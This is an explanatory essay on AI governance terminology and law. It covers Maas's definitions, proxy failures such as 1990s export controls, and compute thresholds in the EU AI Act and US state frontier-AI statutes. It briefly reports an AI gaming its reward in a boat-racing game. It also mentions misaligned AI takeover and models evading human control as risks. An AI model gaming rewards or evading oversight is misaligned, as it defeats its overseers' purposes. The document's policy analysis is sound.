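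This answers the objection about the company that keeps its model. It also makes TAI a property of a system, which somebody could in principle assess before release. But assessing it would require forecasting how a whole economy would respond. Growth models often predict explosive growth once AI can replace human labour in most or all tasks. Economists disagree about what might prevent it, so two of them could accept every test result for a model and still disagree about whether it was transformative.

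Neither kind of growth therefore gives a lawmaker a good test, because actual growth can be measured only when it is too late, and potential growth, though it comes early enough, can't be measured. Karnofsky's test based on jobs is more practical because it measures what the AI can do, which someone could check task by task, and leaves its effects on society to be inferred.

Other writers have returned to broader wording. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype* notes the lack of clarity and uses "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". *Transformative AI and Scenario Planning for AI X-risk* builds on the themes Maas identified and requires "significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". These definitions include political upheaval, which a test based on growth can miss, but someone still has to decide what counts as "radical" or "significant".

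### Strategy, policy and governance

After discussing the technology, Maas turns in the third part of his report to the people trying to govern it. He collects terms for their tools, their field and their theories of change, which are their accounts of how action now would lead to the result they want.

"AI strategy" usually refers to the study of large questions, such as whether a few organisations or many should have access to advanced AI. "AI policy" refers to concrete measures, from voluntary principles and technical standards to legislation. "AI governance" is the broadest term. It can include laws, company rules and informal norms among researchers, as well as the study of all these.

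The boundaries between the field's names are not firm. Maas's appendix defines "AI strategy research" as research into how people can best manage the arrival of advanced AI, and defines the field of AI governance in almost the same way. The second definition is also circular, since it lists "governance" among the subjects that AI governance studies.

*The longtermist AI governance landscape* defines AI governance as "bringing about" norms, laws and institutions that affect what AI does to society. Maas's appendix gives the same list without "bringing about". This small difference in wording changes governance from something that campaigners and officials do into the set of rules and institutions already around them, including bad ones.

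### Names for the field

The names of the field differ mainly in how they treat the distant future. "Long-term AI governance" has as its subject AI, and decisions about AI, that could affect the long-term future. "Longtermist AI governance" usually refers to work motivated by longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a moral priority. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* estimated that only around 60 people worked in AI governance for that reason. If two people drafted the same rule on model testing, one out of concern for future generations and the other to protect today's users, only the first would be doing longtermist work.

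Maas's appendix gives "transformative AI governance" the same definition, word for word, as "long-term AI governance". The definition doesn't mention transformation, and it uses the phrase "long-term AI" without explaining it. Maas himself had used the two names interchangeably. His introduction to a series of forum posts, *Strategic perspectives on long-term AI governance* (Maas, 2022), is now titled *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, although its text still refers to "Long-term AI Governance".

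His definition of the field changed more. Both versions cover the study and shaping of norms, laws and institutions that affect existing and future AI. In 2022 the field's purpose was to "positively shape societal outcomes into the long-term future". In 2023 it was to "help the world choose the role of advanced AI systems in its future" and to navigate the transition to that world.

The later definition allows people to join the field without accepting longtermism. Maas calls for an inclusive field and quotes Allan Dafoe, a leading scholar of AI governance, who recommends work on urgent problems that will also help with extreme ones later. For example, methods developed for auditing hiring software might be useful for testing much more dangerous systems. The word "choose" also makes advanced AI sound less inevitable. But the new definition excludes very little, so it gives funders and new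 researchers less guidance on what to prioritize.

### Theories of change

In an appendix, Maas defines nine further terms for describing how someone might influence AI. Suppose an AI company is about to decide whether to release a model. Its board is a "key actor", the choice is a "key decision", and the company's safety policy is a "lever" the board controls. An outside researcher has no lever but may have an "asset", such as a new test for dangerous behaviour, and a "pathway" to influence, such as advising the board. The "critical moment" may come long before the release, if an earlier choice settles the matter.

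The researcher's choices should also depend on "strategic parameters", facts about the world that determine which actions are worthwhile, such as how soon advanced AI will arrive. Cotra told AXRP that if Open Philanthropy had found no plausible case for TAI within 30 years, it would have put more into work that takes effect slowly, such as programmes for high-school students, and would have talked much less about AI. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* later took the term from Maas and used these parameters as a central tool for comparing possible futures.

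People who disagree about these facts tend to favour different plans. In 2022 Maas described fifteen "strategic perspectives", each a cluster of related views that includes assumptions about technology and politics, a picture of success, historical analogies, and near-term goals. In the 2023 report he calls nearly the same thing a "strategic approach" and treats the analogies as part of a shared view of history.

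In mapping these views, Maas distinguished strategic clarity, where a group has a well-founded plan, from consensus, where everyone has the same plan, and coherence, where different plans at least don't undermine one another. The mapping was not necessarily meant to produce consensus. Two groups could each have a clear plan without their plans being coherent. For example, if one wanted a single international project to build advanced AI and the other wanted many competing developers, one group's success would defeat the other's plan.

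In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues use a simpler term, "strategic visions", for much the same idea. These are high-level views about how to manage the transition to powerful AI. The paper compares them against three dangers: a takeover by misaligned AI, wars caused by competition over AI, and a small group using AI to concentrate power.

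## Frontier AI in research and in law

"Frontier AI" usually means the most capable models at a given time, or models that pass a set threshold of computing power or danger. When Maas wrote in 2023, the term was new to policy, and people already disputed whether a law could rely on it. Three American states have since based statutes on it, and the European Union regulates a similar category under another name. Maas thought definitions based on capabilities were the most promising for regulation, but legislators have mostly used computing power, which he trusted less.

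### Three ways to define a frontier model

The appendix to the LawAI report lists six definitions of a frontier model. Two set a threshold for training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions, used to train a model. One gives 10^26 FLOP as an example. The other covers models within a factor of ten of GPT-4, defined as more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a threshold fifty times lower. Maas calls compute a useful reference point but possibly an unstable proxy, because it may not correspond to the capabilities that worry people.

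Other definitions compare a model with its rivals. One covers models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of today's most advanced models. A stricter version requires a model to exceed them, so the world's second-best model would not qualify. Maas sees some value in the comparison, since people quickly get used to progress in AI and forget how capable the newest systems are. But regulators would have to keep updating their list as new models came out, and older models would drop off it while they were still dangerous, for example because they could help someone design a pathogen. A model that seemed harmless in its first tests may also become dangerous later, when someone modifies it or combines it with other tools. For similar reasons, Seger and others prefer "highly-capable foundation models", a phrase Maas also suggests.

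The remaining approach defines frontier AI directly by dangerous capabilities. It covers highly capable foundation models that could severely threaten public safety, for example by designing chemical weapons, exploiting flaws in safety-critical software or evading human control. This standard doesn't change when a competitor releases a better model, and Maas thinks it is less likely than a compute threshold to become obsolete. But he objects that nobody has settled how to test for such capabilities, let alone how to predict them before a model exists. If a model fails to design a weapon in a test, it may be incapable of doing so, or the testers may have prompted it badly.

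### The case for capability definitions

Maas places the comparative and dangerous-capability definitions in his capability group. He thinks the group's main advantage is that its terms identify the points in AI development that people most need to watch. A regulator who uses these terms can act before AI becomes fully general or transforms the economy. Maas notes that many people think existing language models and biological design tools may help someone misuse biological agents, and a biological design tool need not be general.

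These definitions can also make risks easier to understand. A member of the public learns more from "this model can help build a chemical weapon" than from "this model is close to AGI" or "this model used 10^26 FLOP", and can use it to compare models. Some of the narrower terms are concrete enough to develop into legal language, but others are not, such as "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

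The first drawback is that nobody can be sure the list of abilities includes every dangerous one, especially as new models have often surprised their own developers. Maas replies that anyone managing the risks of a technology faces this problem. That is fair, but a statute with a closed list would still leave regulators unsure what to do with a model that was dangerous in a new way. Someone also has to decide which abilities matter most, and Maas thinks it may help to argue about this openly. He is more worried that a separate term for every risk could overwhelm regulators and the public.

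Measurement is the most serious difficulty for a legislator, because a company may not be able to tell from the phrase "could severely threaten public safety" whether a law applies to it. Drafters therefore look for a proxy term, an easily checked word or number that stands in for what they want to regulate.

### When a rule stops serving its purpose

Governance misspecification occurs when a rule fails because its proxy term does not track, or stops tracking, the rule's purpose. LawAI's later article, *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, illustrates the idea with an experiment from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, assuming it would earn them by racing well. It earned more by driving in tight circles to collect power-ups, crashing into other boats and never finishing the race.

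In one of Maas's legal examples, the US government set export controls in the 1990s to keep powerful computers away from countries that might use them to design missiles or nuclear weapons. It used speed as the proxy, and from 1991 the controls covered any computer capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations per second.

Computers then became much faster, and foreign manufacturers began selling machines that American companies could not export. The controls cost those companies sales while doing less and less to keep powerful computers from adversaries. The Clinton administration responded by raising the threshold to 1,500 million operations per second in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and 12,300 million in 1999. It raised the threshold three more times in 2000, ending at 85,000 million, over 400 times the original figure.

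By then, raising the speed limit in the controls could not fix them. Buyers could link many ordinary computers, which the controls did not cover, into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. The speed of a single computer therefore no longer showed how much computing a country could do. The government nevertheless kept the measure until 2006.

The wording of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 allowed a weapon that the treaty was meant to prevent. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of space, and they promised not to place them "in orbit around the Earth". But that phrase covers only objects that complete a full circuit. The Soviet Union developed a missile that entered an orbital path and came down on its target before finishing one. The treaty did not prohibit this missile, which could strike from space and evade the American early-warning system.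 The United States expanded that system, and in 1979 the Soviets agreed to a ban that specifically mentioned "fractional orbital missiles".

### Remedies and the case for simple rules

The simplest remedy in the LawAI article is to do without a proxy. American antitrust law does this by declaring agreements "in restraint of trade" illegal, without listing kinds of agreement. Courts then have to work out what the phrase means. If drafters need a proxy, they can acknowledge that it is one, state the rule's purpose in the text and tell judges to interpret the rule accordingly. According to the article, there is little evidence on how well such purpose clauses work.

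It also recommends regular reviews and faster updates. Agencies often treat reviews as a formality, and American rulemaking normally requires public comment and a 30-day wait. The Commerce Department has shown that it can move faster. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia then sold modified chips there that complied with the rule. In October 2023 the department announced a ban on the modified chips, which took effect in less than a week but came a year after the original rule.

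An imperfect proxy can still be worth using. The article borrows an example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, who compared a speed limit of 55 miles per hour with an instruction to "drive safely". The limit is imperfect because some people drive safely at 60 and others dangerously at 50. But drivers can follow the number and police can enforce it, and these benefits may outweigh the errors.

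The article applies the same reasoning to President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. The article says some threshold of this kind is almost certainly necessary, but expects any such number to become less useful over time for two reasons. As computing gets cheaper, more developers can afford to exceed the threshold, including some whose models are no longer remarkable. As algorithms improve, developers can build more capable models without exceeding it. Between 2017 and 2021, these two trends cut the cost of training a basic image classifier to 93% accuracy from $1,000 to $5.

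### What legislators chose

The lower of the two levels in the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* describes as models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that developers can integrate into various other systems. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model generally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that a model above this compute threshold may be too narrow to qualify, and that one below it may be general enough.

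The higher level covers models with "systemic risk", which the European Commission (2025) describes as risk that is specific to the most advanced models and can significantly affect the EU market. Article 51 of the Act places a model in this level if it has "high impact capabilities", as judged by benchmarks and other technical tools, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act uses training compute as evidence of capability, presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

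A company that modifies someone else's model may become its provider in law. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the test in the guidelines is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. This test is also only indicative, but it fits poorly with Maas's concern about modified models, because someone could retrain a model to remove its safeguards with far less compute.

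The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a frontier model by its training compute, as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

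All frontier developers in California must publish a short report on each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large ones must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by the model without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. California thus uses compute and revenue to decide which companies have duties, then requires the largest to look for dangerous capabilities. This avoids much of the difficulty of a definition based on capabilities, because a company knows the law applies before anyone has tested its model.

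The version of New York's RAISE Act that the State Senate published before the amendment covered models that exceeded both 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs. It also covered models made by "knowledge distillation", in which a developer uses a large model to train another, if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced these criteria with California's definitions. A distilled model now appears to count only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations, so the amendment removed one of the few provisions aimed at capable models that are cheap to train.

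The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the California and New York laws as identical in scope, apart from a few qualifiers in New York's, such as an exemption for academic research at accredited colleges in the state. Illinois adopted the same thresholds in SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026, and added yearly independent audits for large developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since developers of advanced models will operate in all of them.

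### One model under four laws

Suppose a company with $300 million in revenue trains a general-purpose chatbot, Heron, with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and offers it in the EU and all three states. It later adds 5 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26. Its revenue then grows to $600 million. The table shows the duties once all of them have taken effect. New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's law take effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois framework and audit duties take effect a year later.

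| Law | Heron at 6 × 10^25 FLOP, revenue $300 million | Heron at 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, revenue $300 million | Heron at 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, revenue $600 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose model, presumed to have systemic risk | No change | No change |
| California SB 53 | Not a frontier model | Frontier model: publish a report, report incidents | Large developer from the next calendar year: safety framework as well |
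| New York RAISE Act | Not a frontier model | As in California | As in California, plus a disclosure statement filed with the state |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not a frontier model | As in California | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit |

The states would treat Heron the same whether the extra training had made it better at planning cyberattacks or only more polite. Revenue is an even cruder measure, since a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few sales would not count as large, however dangerous its model. The revenue threshold does serve California's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

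### How well the definitions work

The main strengths of these laws are that they are precise and that companies can tell in advance whether they apply. A developer plans its computing budget before training and knows last year's revenue. California's definition includes a company that has started training and intends to pass the threshold. In the EU, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a developer may have to notify the Commission before training is complete. Outsiders have more trouble checking the numbers, because the developer holds the training records.

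The definitions are weaker on coverage. A specialised biological design tool could fall outside all four laws, however much compute its developer used, because each law covers only general models. Biden's order had a separate threshold for such tools. SB 53 itself states that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation.

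Missing a dangerous model matters more than covering a harmless one. If SB 53 covers a harmless model, the developer mostly has to publish documents and report incidents, whereas the export controls of the 1990s stopped companies from selling computers. The speed-limit argument is therefore a good defence of a threshold that covers some harmless models, but a weaker defence of one that misses a model capable of helping to kill thousands of people.

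The EU's lower threshold seems to have the opposite problem, in that it no longer singles out the most advanced models. One of the definitions in Maas's appendix implies that GPT-4, released in 2023, used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, only about twice the EU threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. An amount of compute that once set a model apart can therefore become ordinary within three years. Compute may still track capability, since the newer models may all be more capable than GPT-4 was.

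The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law. MLex's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025) reported that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission had made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026 but had put off work on the criteria for designating individual models. As of April, it had not committed to a new threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged an update.

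By contrast, the states schedule reviews but have no quick way to act on them. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after. It must aim for simple definitions that companies can apply early and outsiders can verify. These criteria are close to the tests Maas adopted. New York's reports begin in 2028, and the version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed requires them from 2029.

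An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators replaced this power with the yearly recommendations, so only legislators can change the threshold. SB 53 instructs courts to interpret it liberally in light of its purposes, much as the LawAI article advises. That may help with a phrase like "materially contribute", but it does not let courts lower a numerical threshold from 10^26 to 10^25.
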